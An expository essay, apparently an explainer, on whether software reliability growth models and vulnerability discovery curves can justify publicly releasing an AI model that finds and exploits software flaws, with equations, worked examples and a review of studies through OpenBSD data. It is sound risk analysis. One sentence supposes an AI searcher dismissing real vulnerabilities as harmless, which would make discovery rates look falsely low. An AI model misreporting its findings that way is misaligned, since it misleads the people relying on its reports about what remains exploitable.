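# Reliability growth models as release criteria for AI systems that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities

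## The release rule and the reliability models it rests on

Software reliability growth models describe statistically how a program's failures become rarer as testers find and remove faults. Since the early 1970s, engineers have used them to estimate how many faults remain in a product and to decide when it can ship. Users included AT&T, whose telephone switching systems ran on several million lines of code. *Using Software Reliability Models to Predict Field Failure Rates* (1988) presents such measurement as a way to judge whether software is ready to deploy.

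The same reasoning might apply to a release decision that AI has created. Suppose a developer has a model that can find flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. The developer lets defenders use it first, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The defenders search browsers, operating systems and libraries, and the maintainers fix the flaws they report. Reports are frequent in the first weeks but rare months later. Someone at the company then proposes releasing the model to everybody, arguing that an attacker who gets it will find little left to use.

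Such a proposal needs a release rule, a stated condition on the discovery data that must hold before release, such as a maximum rate of new finds. A conventional test team searches the product that will be shipped, whereas here defenders use the AI system to search other people's software, and the developer then ships the AI system.

A vulnerability is a software fault that an attacker can use to break a security rule of the system, for example to read another user's files. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a code change that removes the fault, and it protects only machines that have it installed. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the software's maker has a patch ready. Most vulnerabilities that become public get a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures.

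A finder is anyone or anything that looks for vulnerabilities, whether a person, a tool, or an AI model with its workflow and budget. A finder's reach is the set of vulnerabilities it would discover if it searched forever. Residual vulnerabilities are those still in the software after the fixes made so far. Depletion is a real fall in their number, as opposed to a fall in reports.

### The exponential curve and its rivals

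The cumulative number of finds, plotted against time or search effort, gives a discovery curve, and the slope of that curve is the discovery rate. The standard formula for it comes from Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*. It follows from one assumption, which Malaiya, in *Vulnerability Discovery Models*, uses to derive the curve: testers find faults at a rate proportional to the number still present. Let a be the number of faults that testers could expect to find if they carried on for ever, b the rate at which any single fault comes to light, and m(t) the expected number of finds by time t. Then

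dm/dt = b(a − m), with m(0) = 0,

and the solution is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

Differentiating m(t) gives the discovery rate, ab·e^(−bt). Subtracting m(t) from a gives the expected residual, a·e^(−bt). The rate is therefore always b times the residual. This makes a release rule attractive because anyone with a good estimate of b can use the number of reports last month to estimate how many vulnerabilities remain, which cannot be counted directly.

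Real finds scatter around the curve. Goel and Okumoto treated them as a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, in which the number of finds in any interval has a Poisson distribution whose mean is the rise in m(t) over that interval. The chance of no find at all in the x weeks after week T is then

R(x | T) = exp(−[m(T + x) − m(T)]) = exp(−a·e^(−bT)·(1 − e^(−bx))).

Jelinski and Moranda published a closely related model in 1972. In their model, the software starts with a [fixed but unknown]() number of faults, N, and the waiting times between failures follow an exponential distribution.

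In *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, Littlewood and Sofer describe the original model as assuming that programmers fix each fault the instant it causes a failure, and that every fix lowers the failure rate by the same amount. After i − 1 fixes the rate is φ(N − i + 1), where N is the initial number of faults and φ is the contribution of a single fault. Littlewood and Sofer doubt that every fix lowers the rate equally, since nobody who fixes a fault knows whether it was large or small. They also report that the usual method of estimating N often implies far too early that a program has no faults left.

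The Jelinski-Moranda and Goel-Okumoto models give the same exponential curve on average. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (Pai, 2013) explains that they differ in the total number of faults, which is a definite number in Jelinski-Moranda and an expected value in Goel-Okumoto. *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) lists the conditions both models need: every fault is equally likely to turn up and equally severe, failures are independent, fixes are immediate and introduce no new faults, and the software is later used much as it was when the data were collected. It also shows that the exponential curve often looks right because it is a first approximation to the curve for any finite number of faults, though it is exact only when all the faults are equally easy to trigger.

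They seldom are. In Musa and Okumoto (1984), *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, the early finds are the faults most likely to cause failures, and each later fix improves matters by less. With λ₀ for the initial rate and θ for the speed of decline,

m(t) = (1/θ)·ln(λ₀θt + 1),

and the rate is λ₀/(λ₀θt + 1). This curve flattens but never levels off. It has no finite total, so "how many are left?" has no answer under it; one can only ask how many will turn up in a given period.

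### Choosing a date

In 1980 Okumoto and Goel turned the curve into a release date. Huang and Lyu (2005), in *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency*, credit them with the first release policy built on costs and benefits. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, restate it with three prices: c₁ for fixing a fault during testing, c₂ for fixing one after release, and c₃ for a week of testing. If the software has a working life of L weeks and ships in week T, the expected cost is

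C(T) = c₁·m(T) + c₂·[m(L) − m(T)] + c₃·T.

Another week of testing costs c₃ and saves c₂ − c₁ on every fault it brings to light. Testing therefore pays for as long as the discovery rate stays above c₃/(c₂ − c₁), and the cheapest date is the one on which the rate falls to that value:

T₀ = (1/b)·ln[ab(c₂ − c₁)/c₃].

If the rate starts below the threshold, the cheapest policy is not to test at all.

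Okumoto and Goel's other criterion leaves money out. The developer picks a period x and a required probability R₀, and ships at the first T for which the chance of a failure-free period reaches R₀. Solving the expression for R(x | T) gives

T = (1/b)·ln[a(1 − e^(−bx))/ln(1/R₀)].

A later paper, *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015), combines the two criteria by looking for a compromise between cost and reliability. With a = 143.32 and b = 0.1246, estimated from the failures of a real-time command and control system, it arrives at T = 42.72 and a reliability of 0.92. In a second case, no date satisfies both goals, and the compromise is T = 34.68, with a reliability of 0.80 and a cost still above the stated limit. Such a method will trade safety for money whenever the budget is tight. That may be acceptable for ordinary software, but it would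 need strong justification for a tool that attackers can use.

All these formulas treat a and b as known, but in practice they are estimates based on the finds. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, accounted for that uncertainty by continuing testing until the model shows, at a chosen level of confidence, that the failure rate has met its target. Their sample project had recorded 98 failures. The best estimate of the eventual total was 105, which left seven to come, but the 95% limits were 101 and 115, which left between three and seventeen. The current failure rate was most likely 0.85 per hour of processor time, and they could say with 95% confidence that it did not exceed 1.47.

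### A worked example

If a is exactly 200 vulnerabilities and b is exactly 0.05 per week, the finder starts by discovering ten vulnerabilities a week.

| Week | Expected finds so far | Expected residual | Finds per week | Chance of no find in the next four weeks | Chance that none remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 10 | about 0% | about 0% |
| 30 | 155 | 45 | 2.2 | 0.03% | about 0% |
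| 60 | 190 | 10 | 0.5 | 16% | 0.005% |
| 90 | 198 | 2.2 | 0.11 | 67% | 11% |
| 131 | 199.7 | 0.29 | 0.014 | 95% | 75% |

By week 60 the finder has discovered 95% of the vulnerabilities, and the discovery rate has dropped to a twentieth of its starting value. About ten vulnerabilities remain, even though the curve looks flat on a chart, and the chance of finding none in the next four weeks is only 16% (14% if exactly ten remain, as in Jelinski and Moranda's version). A rule that requires a 95% chance of no finds in four weeks is not met until about week 131, more than a year later. Even then, there is a one in four chance that at least one vulnerability remains.

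Either date can be the cheapest, depending on the costs assumed. If a fix costs 1 unit during testing and 10 after release, roughly the ratio that Huang and Lyu report, and a week of testing costs 4.5 units, the cheapest release is at week 60. For week 131 to be the cheapest, a vulnerability missed in testing would have to cost about 320 units. The cost rule is therefore of little use for choosing a date until someone estimates the cost of a successful attack.

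The choice of curve matters even more. A logarithmic curve can also start at ten finds a week and fall to half a find a week by week 60. It then predicts about 24 more finds by week 131, while the exponential curve predicts fewer than ten. Under the logarithmic curve, the 95% rule is not met for about 47 years. Fitting that curve to the 190 finds made by week 60, instead of the starting rate, shortens the wait by only about two years.

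### From the curve to the release of a model

A developer who argues from a low discovery rate to the release of an AI model relies on five premises:

1. The curve fits, and goes on fitting beyond the data.
2. The finders behind the data represent the attackers who will get the model.
3. Maintainers fix what the finders report, and users install the fixes.
4. New code does not replace the vulnerabilities that the fixes remove.
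5. The residue is small enough for the harm at stake.

Conventional release decisions need versions of most of these, but there the developer controls more of what makes them true.

A falling rate of bug discovery is evidence that some kinds of bugs are running out, though not necessarily all of them. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson imagined an attacker and a defender both looking for bugs in a large product; Harvard's summary of the paper quotes the figures. The product has a million bugs, each of which appears on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for a thousand hours can therefore expect to find one bug. A defender who tests for ten million hours removes about 10,000 bugs, but there is only a 1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them.

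A product like that would not show a steep fall in its discovery rate, since ten million hours of testing would lower the rate by only about 1%, but a product with a mixture of easy and hard-to-find vulnerabilities could. If the product in the worked example had, besides its 200 vulnerabilities, another 1,000 that the same finder discovers five hundred times more slowly, the rate at week 60 would be 0.6 a week instead of 0.5, a difference that a few months of data could not reveal. About 1,000 vulnerabilities would remain instead of ten. By week 131 the slow ones would be noticeable, because the true chance of four weeks without a find would be 64% instead of 95%. A strict threshold therefore offers some protection, provided that the developer checks it against the finds that keep arriving and not just against the fitted curve. It offers none against a new kind of finder that easily discovers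 those 1,000.

The fit also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. According to Lyu, Musa argued in 1975 that a program's running time is a better measure than calendar time because it reflects how intensively the software is being tested. If defenders halve their search effort, weekly reports also halve, even though the software has no fewer vulnerabilities. In *Software Security Readiness and Deployment*, Bhattacharya, Singh and Williams propose using reliability growth models to judge when a product is secure enough to release, and they warn that the discovery rate depends on searchers' effort and skill. For an AI system, the natural measure of effort would be the computing power used in the search.

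Releasing the model immediately changes the search effort. Suppose the developer releases it at week 60 and total search effort rises tenfold. Friendly and hostile searchers would together find between eight and nine of the ten remaining vulnerabilities within four weeks. The earlier rate of half a find a week depended on the defenders' effort as much as on the software.

Conventional reliability figures describe ordinary use rather than attacks. Musa and Ackerman tell testers to draw up an operational profile, which lists the inputs users will supply and how often, and to choose test cases in the same proportions. The failure rate in the laboratory then predicts the failure rate in the field. A fault triggered by one input in a billion barely affects that rate, and for most purposes it hardly matters.

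An attacker chooses inputs rather than drawing them from the operational profile. Lyu defines a fault's fail set as the inputs that make it cause a failure, and explains that the fault's importance depends on the size of this set and how often its members come up in use. An attacker who has worked out one member of the set can send only that input, so even a one-in-a-billion fault causes a failure every time. This is why years of running smoothly are weak evidence of security, and why Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, wanted a measure of how well a system stays free of breaches under particular operating conditions, including attack.

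This objection applies less to discovery data from an AI model, because the defenders who produced the data were also choosing inputs to find vulnerabilities, not just using the software. But attackers may search in different places. They may give the model a different workflow or a larger budget, pair it with another tool, or point it at old router firmware that no defender thought worth the money. Each of these changes which vulnerabilities the model can find. If 20 vulnerabilities can be found with the attackers' setup but not the defenders', all 20 will still be there at week 60 and at week 131, and the defenders' discovery curve will not reflect them.

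The equations treat a fault as removed as soon as it is discovered. Malaiya's account of risk starts with vulnerabilities that have been discovered but not patched, and patches that users have not applied. In the worked example, a twelve-week delay between discovery and an installed patch leaves about 18 vulnerabilities open at week 60, compared with ten under the formula. All 200 remain open for users who never update. These users may be worse off than before the search began, because an attacker can find the fault by comparing the patched code with the old code. A developer testing its own product can delay the release until the fixes are in, but the developer of an AI finder depends on thousands of maintainers to write patches and on everyone who runs their software to install them.

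New code keeps adding vulnerabilities while finders remove them. If it adds k a week, the expected residual settles at k/b instead of falling to zero. With b = 0.05, one new vulnerability every two weeks keeps the residual at ten and the rate at half a find a week. These match the table's figures for week 60, but further searching no longer improves them and the 95% rule never holds. Malaiya describes a similar case, in which the total of known vulnerabilities across four Windows releases rose in nearly a straight line between 1998 and 2009, by about 45 a year, to around 500. Steady growth in the code and a steady number of finders would produce such a line, though Malaiya says the pattern needs further investigation.

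A threshold for one program gives little information about software in general. If 100 independent programs each just meet the 95% rule, together they contain about 28 residual vulnerabilities, and the chance that none is found in four weeks is 0.6%. An attacker who will accept any target needs only one of the 28, but entering a particular organisation is harder because it requires a vulnerability in the software that organisation runs.

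Whether 28 is too many depends on what an attacker can do with them. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor objects to the saying that attackers need just one vulnerability while defenders have to be perfect. Finding and fixing bugs is only part of a security team's work, and an imperfect defence still has value. This is a fair point in favour of release, because a vulnerability in a program that runs with few privileges on a closely monitored network may give an attacker very little. But Gaynor also warns that a team can misjudge its opponents and, even after rigorous work, wrongly conclude that it is safe. Remaining flaws that an amateur could not exploit may be enough for an intelligence service, and both can use a model on general release.

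## How reliability models performed on conventional software

By the mid-1980s engineers had many reliability growth models to choose from, and two models fitted to the same failure record could produce very different predictions of a program's future reliability. In *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986) developed ways to check which model's predictions had been accurate so far for a given program, rather than trying to find the best model overall.

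Their method tests a model by forecasting each failure from the ones before it. The analyst fits the model to the first i − 1 waiting times between failures and uses it to predict the distribution of the next one, Fᵢ. When the next failure comes, after a wait of tᵢ, the analyst computes uᵢ = Fᵢ(tᵢ), the model's probability of a wait no longer than that, then adds the new wait to the data and repeats. If the model is good, the u values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it is optimistic, it predicts longer waits than occur, and the u values bunch near 0. A model that is optimistic early and pessimistic later can still produce u values that look evenly spread overall, so the analyst also checks them for a trend over time. To compare two models, the analyst multiplies together the probability densities each assigned to the observed waits and prefers the model with the larger product.

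The models' forecasts varied widely in quality on real failure data. The Jelinski-Moranda model, fitted in the usual way, predicted extremely poorly, while some other models did quite well. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) conclude in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that nobody can pick the right model in advance, but that an analyst can learn which to trust, if any, by tracking their forecasts for a while. This is easier when finds are frequent than near the end of a search. In the worked example above, the exponential curve predicts only about two finds after week 90, so a developer would have very little data to check it against from then on.

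A US National Academies panel on defence systems was less hopeful, concluding that the models have "at best, limited use" for predicting the reliability of software in development (National Research Council, *Software Reliability Growth*, 2015). Its main reason was that fixes sometimes introduce new defects, so reliability does not rise steadily. It added that the same software can be more or less reliable depending on how people use it. Many developers also keep working until every automated test passes, which leaves no failures to fit a model to. The simplest model the panel listed uses the share of test runs that fail, so it then estimates reliability at 100%. The panel preferred predictions from properties of the code, such as its complexity and how much of it has changed recently.

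The panel was writing about software that is still changing fast. The models may work better for a mature library that defenders search for vulnerabilities, although bad fixes remain a problem there too. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the harm a bad fix can do has no upper limit, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time afterwards.

### Faults that take thousands of years to appear

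Testing can leave behind faults that rarely cause errors. In 1984 Adams published data on failures in IBM's large software systems. According to Littlewood and Strigini, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

Suppose a program has 300 faults, and 100 of them are slow faults of this kind, which together cause 0.02 failures per machine per year. If testers run the program on ten machines for a year, they can expect 0.2 failures from the slow faults and have an 82% chance of seeing none. If they see none, the discovery curve is the same as it would be without the slow faults. When an analyst fits an exponential curve to the data, the estimate of *a*, the eventual total number of faults, covers only the other 200. If 50,000 customers then run the program continuously, the slow faults will cause about 1,000 failures a year, or about one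 per customer every fifty years.

An ordinary customer can reasonably ignore faults that rarely occur, because removing a few frequent ones early brings most of the benefit and every further fix carries some risk. That reasoning doesn't apply to an attacker who can choose the input that triggers a rare fault.

The 5,000-year figure is for ordinary use by mainframe customers. Someone reading the source code might find the same fault in an afternoon, so Adams's rates don't carry over directly to a search for vulnerabilities. The wide spread of the rates may still carry over, as the earlier example with 1,000 slow vulnerabilities assumed.

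### What a quiet period proves

Perhaps the developer could do without a curve and simply wait for a long period with no finds. Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much such a period proves. Suppose that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, and that a program has run for time t without one. The chance of that happening is e^(−λt). Littlewood and Strigini represent an observer with no prior information by treating all values of λ as equally plausible. Bayes' theorem multiplies this flat prior by e^(−λt) and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1:

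p(λ | no failure in t) = t·e^(−λt).

For a given λ, the program survives a further period x with probability e^(−λx). Averaging over all the possible values of λ gives

R(x | t) = ∫ e^(−λx)·t·e^(−λt) dλ = t/(t + x), with λ running from 0 to infinity.

When x equals t, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of lasting another year. To have a 95% chance of surviving a given period, it must already have run nineteen times as long without failing. The release rule in the worked example required a 95% chance of no finds in four weeks. If the only evidence were the absence of finds, meeting that rule would take 76 weeks without one, with search effort held constant throughout. A 95% chance of a year without finds would take nineteen years without one.

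The flat prior gives a great deal of weight to very high failure rates, and Littlewood and Strigini call it rather unrealistic. They chose it because a more common way of representing ignorance does not work when no failures have been observed. They add that classical statistics usually gives answers within a factor of ten of theirs.

A better-informed observer could start with a more favourable prior, but a test much shorter than the required running time would add very little to it. Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and that has run for only a thousand hours in testing, with no failures. To conclude after the test that the program meets the requirement, an observer must have believed beforehand that it had at least about a 46% chance of lasting a million hours.

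A good record with earlier products is also limited evidence that the next one will succeed. If a development method has succeeded on all n earlier products, an observer who started with no information should expect it to succeed on the next with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product would still have a one in twelve chance of failure.

The formula also assumes that conditions stay the same. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* describes the cryptographic processors that banks use to protect cash machine PINs. These had been around for about twenty years without a published attack, mostly because few people outside the payment industry paid them any attention. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

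Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing would take for flight control software, where the target may be a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. At that rate, one test machine would take over a million years, on average, to produce one failure, and ten thousand machines running in parallel would take 114 years.

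A growth model also uses the failures that testers see along the way, but when Butler and Finelli applied one to six programs from an earlier experiment, the estimated testing times were still very long. In the first program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bugs, and the decline fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale fairly well. Extending that line implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and that the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend continued that far. For a slower system, which receives one input a minute and which testers can run a thousand times faster than real time, the wait was still between 19 and 66 years.

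A release rule for one program is far less strict than the standard for flight control. At week 131 of the worked example, the finder makes about one discovery every seventy weeks, which a patient defender could measure. Defenders can also run thousands of copies of an AI model at once, which reduces the calendar time but not the total searching required.

### How slowly the failure rate can fall

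Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, avoided the choice of curve altogether by asking how bad things could be after a given amount of testing. Consider one fault that causes failures at rate λ. It escapes testing for time t with probability e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate afterwards is

λ·e^(−λt).

A fault with a high λ has almost certainly come to light by then, and one with a very low λ does little harm. The worst fault lies in between. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = 1/t, for which the contribution is 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than this on average, so a program that started with N faults has an expected failure rate of at most

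N/(e·t).

The bound does not depend on how failure rates vary from fault to fault, or on which failures the testers have seen. It needs an estimate of N, and it assumes that the software is used in the same way throughout, that each fault fails independently of the others, and that programmers fix each fault perfectly the first time it causes a failure. If a fault has to cause d failures before anybody fixes it, the bound becomes N·d/(e·t). The value of d can be large. According to Anderson, Adams found that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them.

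In the worked example, which has 200 vulnerabilities, the bound allows 1.2 finds a week at week 60, while the exponential curve predicts 0.5. At week 131 the bound allows 0.56 a week, about forty times the exponential figure. The defenders would have to search for about 110 years before the bound guaranteed a 95% chance of four weeks without a find. The exponential curve gives 131 weeks because it assumes that all vulnerabilities are equally easy to find.

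Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, extended the bound to longer periods. If the program started with one fault, its chance of surviving a further period x after testing for t is at least

1 − [x/(t + x)]·(1 + x/t)^(−t/x),

and for N faults one raises this expression to the power N. The table compares the results with the flat prior.

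| What the observer assumes | Next t/10 | Next t | Next 10t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior, no failure during t | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| One fault at the start | 96% | 75% | 28% |
| Five faults at the start | 84% | 24% | 0.2% |
| A 10% chance that there was one fault | 99.6% | 97.5% | 93% |

The first row applies only if the test had no failures, whereas the rows for one and five faults allow for failures that programmers have fixed. The last row does best over long periods because it is based on the belief that the program has a nine in ten chance of being perfect and never failing. That belief might be reasonable for a short program that has been mathematically proven correct, but it is hardly reasonable for a web browser.

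The worst-case bound may be too pessimistic for most programs. Bishop and Bloomfield's *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* obtains a less pessimistic bound by assuming that failure rates follow a log-normal distribution, as earlier research had suggested. However, Brady, Anderson and Ball's *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability* argues that large systems do improve about as slowly as possible.

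Their argument has two steps. Let N(t) be the number of faults left after t tests and E(t) the chance that the next test fails. Every failure leads to a fix, so N falls at rate E. Now consider the sum N + E·t. Its rate of change is −E + E + t·dE/dt, or simply t·dE/dt, which is negative because the failure rate is falling. The sum starts at N₀, the initial number of faults, and can never exceed it. Hence E·t stays below some constant k no larger than N₀, and

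E ≤ k/t.

The second step is the claim that in a large system the failure rate E stays close to k/t for a very long time. This happens if faults differ widely in how often they appear, with about as many thousand-hour faults (those that each appear about once every thousand hours) as ten-thousand-hour or hundred-thousand-hour faults. After ten thousand hours of testing, nearly all the thousand-hour faults are gone and nearly all the hundred-thousand-hour faults remain. Testing for ten times as long removes roughly one more group of faults and cuts the failure rate to a tenth. Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic curve behaves the same way in the long run.

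The first step holds under its assumptions, but the second depends on how much vulnerabilities differ in ease of discovery. In the worked example, where all vulnerabilities are equally easy to find, E·t rises for twenty weeks and then falls sharply, and the failure rate soon falls much faster than 1/t. Brady and colleagues argue that ease of discovery varies widely, based on Adams's tables, which they read as showing nearly the same distribution of fault rates across many IBM products. Their reading depends on an interpretation of what the tables measure that Adams does not share.

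Littlewood and Strigini give an independent example from testing a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. If the failure rate had followed 1/t, both would have grown by the same factor, so this program improved even more slowly. This is only one program, but Littlewood and Strigini say they have consistently seen diminishing returns in their work.

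Brady and colleagues also examine what happens when testers cover only part of a program. If they run t tests on a tenth of it, that tenth becomes as reliable as if they had spread 10t tests over the whole program, but the other nine tenths do not improve. The testers' failure rate is therefore a very poor guide to what customers will experience. Brady and colleagues, one of whom ran a software company, report that a test team usually makes rapid progress until it reaches diminishing returns, and that a new tester then often finds several important bugs quite quickly. A developer whose discovery curve has flattened would do well to bring in a new tester before release.

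### The bug that the defender misses

Anderson's example of an attacker and a defender, introduced above, turns this statistical difficulty into a contest. The defender tests for ten million hours a year and the attacker for a thousand, yet after a year there is only a 1% chance that the defender has found the attacker's one bug. (Anderson's paper prints 10%, ten times what its own inputs imply.)

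After ten years the defender has found about 95,000 of the million bugs, but there is only a 9.5% chance that these include the first bug the attacker found. By then the attacker has found about nine more. The defender would need 69 years for a 50% chance of finding any given bug, and 300 years for a 95% chance.

The defender could face worse figures than these. If each bug appeared once in ten million hours of testing instead of once in a billion, the defender would remove 632,000 of them in the first year. The attacker would still find about 37 in the following year, compared with 100 if the defender had done nothing. This is Bishop and Bloomfield's worst case, in which each bug takes about as long to appear as the defender has spent testing.

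The example treats all bugs as equally hard to find and the two searches as independent. In real software, some bugs are easier to find than others, and both sides tend to find those first, so the defender will have fixed a larger share of the bugs the attacker finds. Two people who run the same AI model with similar instructions should find even more of the same bugs. Anderson also mentions that a compiler change might remove a whole class of bugs at once, or that designers might make the security-critical part of the system small enough to search thoroughly. If only one bug in a hundred matters for security, the attacker needs a hundred times as much testing, which Anderson thinks a group of volunteers could supply.

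In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, Anderson considers what happens when bugs become easier for everyone to find, for instance because a company publishes its source code. Suppose the failure rate after testing for time t is K/t, where K is a constant that reflects the initial quality of the code, and both sides have always worked under the new conditions. Then the change doesn't affect how quickly attackers find bugs, because they search faster but defenders have already removed proportionately more bugs.

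When a new AI model arrives partway through a product's life, defenders have to catch up. Suppose people have already searched a program for H hours, and the new model makes each hour of search as productive as ten were before. An attacker who gets the model at once will find vulnerabilities at ten times the old rate of K/H, where K is a constant. If defenders use the model first for s hours, the attacker's rate becomes 10K/(H + 10s), which falls to the old rate when s reaches 0.9H. After ten years of earlier searching, defenders would need nine years at the same number of hours a year, or about eleven months at ten times that number. This assumes that the model speeds up every discovery equally, that it finds no vulnerabilities that were previously out of reach, and that fixes are immediate. Anderson notes, however, that vendors delay fixes and that customers often have good reasons to put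 off installing them.

### Modest targets under stable use

The models can still be useful for the conventional software they were designed for. Littlewood and Strigini, who helped set out the models' limits, also write that engineers can often obtain accurate predictions and can tell when to trust them. They cite industrial projects in which predictions from testing proved accurate in later operation because the testers had chosen inputs in the same proportions as real users. *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software* (Schneidewind, 1997) recommends using such predictions for the flight software of NASA's Space Shuttle, together with safety criteria, risk analysis and rules for when to stop testing.

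Analysts can also recalibrate a model that errs consistently, and *Forecasting Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 1989) shows that this sometimes makes its predictions more accurate. Recalibration uses the same u values that reveal the errors. If 30% of past failures occurred within the time in which the model had predicted only a 10% chance of failure, the analyst reads its next 10% prediction as 30%. This works as long as the model keeps making the same kind of error.

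Some methods can also handle limited changes in how software is used. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate what testers can still claim about reliability when the mix of demands in operation differs from the mix in the tests. To apply this to attackers, an analyst would need to know roughly what they will try and how often.

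In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and found its main message still valid, but denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and the main doubt had become whether the test equipment would reliably recognise a failure. The same doubt applies when an AI searches for vulnerabilities, since an AI that dismisses real ones as harmless will also produce a reassuringly low rate of findings.

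Some regulators limit how reliable designers may assume software to be. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite British nuclear guidance under which plant designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. A plant that needed higher reliability had to have a separate safety mechanism.

Littlewood and Strigini said in 2011 that if they rewrote their paper they would put more emphasis on how confident an engineer can be in a claim. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) formalizes such reasoning. The simplest conservative calculation assumes the worst wherever the expert is unsure. Suppose a developer's analysts are 90% sure that attackers will search much as the defenders did, and that in this case there is a 5%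 chance of a new find in the first four weeks after release. If they know nothing about the other case, they must assume that a new find is certain there. The overall chance is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5%. Further months of searching by the same defenders without a find could reduce the 5% but not the 10%.

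## OpenBSD and the first vulnerability discovery curves

Reliability growth models were about thirty years old before anyone fitted them to the vulnerabilities that people report in released software. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, did so in 2004, and a journal published the work in 2005. The aim was to learn whether finding and publishing vulnerabilities does any measurable good. Publishing one has a cost, because attackers learn about the flaw at the same time as users, and many users take months to install the patch. Call the damage from those attacks D. If an attacker finds the flaw first, there is extra damage, E, from the period in which nobody else knows about it. With p for the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw unaided, publishing reduces the expected damage only if

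p(D + E) > D.

The size of p depends on how much searching depletes a program's vulnerabilities. If a program has so many that years of searching hardly reduce their number, attackers will rarely find one that defenders have already fixed, and the defenders' work protects few people. In that case, giving defenders early access to an AI model would also achieve little.

Rescorla's data came from ICAT, an index of published vulnerabilities that later became the US National Vulnerability Database. ICAT did not record when a flaw entered a program, so Rescorla looked up the release date of the earliest version listed as affected. This gave usable ages for 1,391 vulnerabilities.

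Rescorla looked for depletion in particular products by counting the vulnerabilities found each quarter in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and fitting both a straight line and Goel and Okumoto's exponential curve to each product's counts. None of the fits showed a significant trend. The line for Windows NT sloped slightly upwards, and its counts were so irregular that the exponential fit failed.

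Rescorla also applied the Laplace test, which later studies of OpenBSD repeated. It compares the average date of the finds with the midpoint of the record. If n finds arrive at a constant rate over a period T, then

U = (average date − T/2) / (T/√(12n))

behaves like a standard normal variable, and researchers usually take a value below −1.96 as significant evidence that the rate is falling. The four products crossed that line only at the very end of their records, where the data were least complete.

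Grouping the vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code gave much the same result. Of the four groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Rescorla then pooled all the data, knowing this would exaggerate depletion. A program released in 2000 cannot have a five-year-old vulnerability in 2003, so old vulnerabilities are bound to look scarce. The pooled exponential curve has a half-life of 2.8 years and a total of 1,521 vulnerabilities. Taken literally, this would mean finders had already discovered 91% of the vulnerabilities in more than thirty programs, including Windows 2000 and Internet Explorer, and that only 130 were left.

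Rescorla drew no such conclusion. The paper argues that the data cannot rule out a constant discovery rate, and that any depletion is slow.

### Fifty-four months of OpenBSD 2.2

*Software Security Growth Modeling* (Ozment, 2005) took a more careful approach, studying one system, OpenBSD, and dating each flaw from the source code. OpenBSD is a free Unix-like operating system whose developers emphasise secure programming and publish every change they make to the code. Ozment started with version 2.2, from December 1997, because the developers had fixed vulnerabilities in the two previous versions without announcing them. For each vulnerability that became known up to May 2002, Ozment searched old versions of the code for where the flaw first appeared, and kept it only if it was already present in 2.2.

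This produced a list of 79 flaws, some of which were found together. A person who finds one careless piece of code tends to look for more like it, and outside suppliers, such as the makers of the mail program Sendmail, often fixed several secret flaws in a single update. Since reliability models assume that flaws are found independently, Ozment made another list, with 68 entries, that counted each such group once.

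Ozment tested seven models on both lists, using the forecasting checks of Abdel-Ghaly and colleagues. All seven failed on the list of 79, but three passed on the list of 68, where Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic model forecast best. Ozment warned that filtering data is always suspect, even with a good theoretical reason for it.

| Model | Finds per day, December 1997 | Finds per day, May 2002 | Expected days to next find | Estimated share found |
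|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.059 | 0.031 | 42.5 | 58.4% |
| Geometric | 0.062 | 0.030 | 33.1 | 50.5% |
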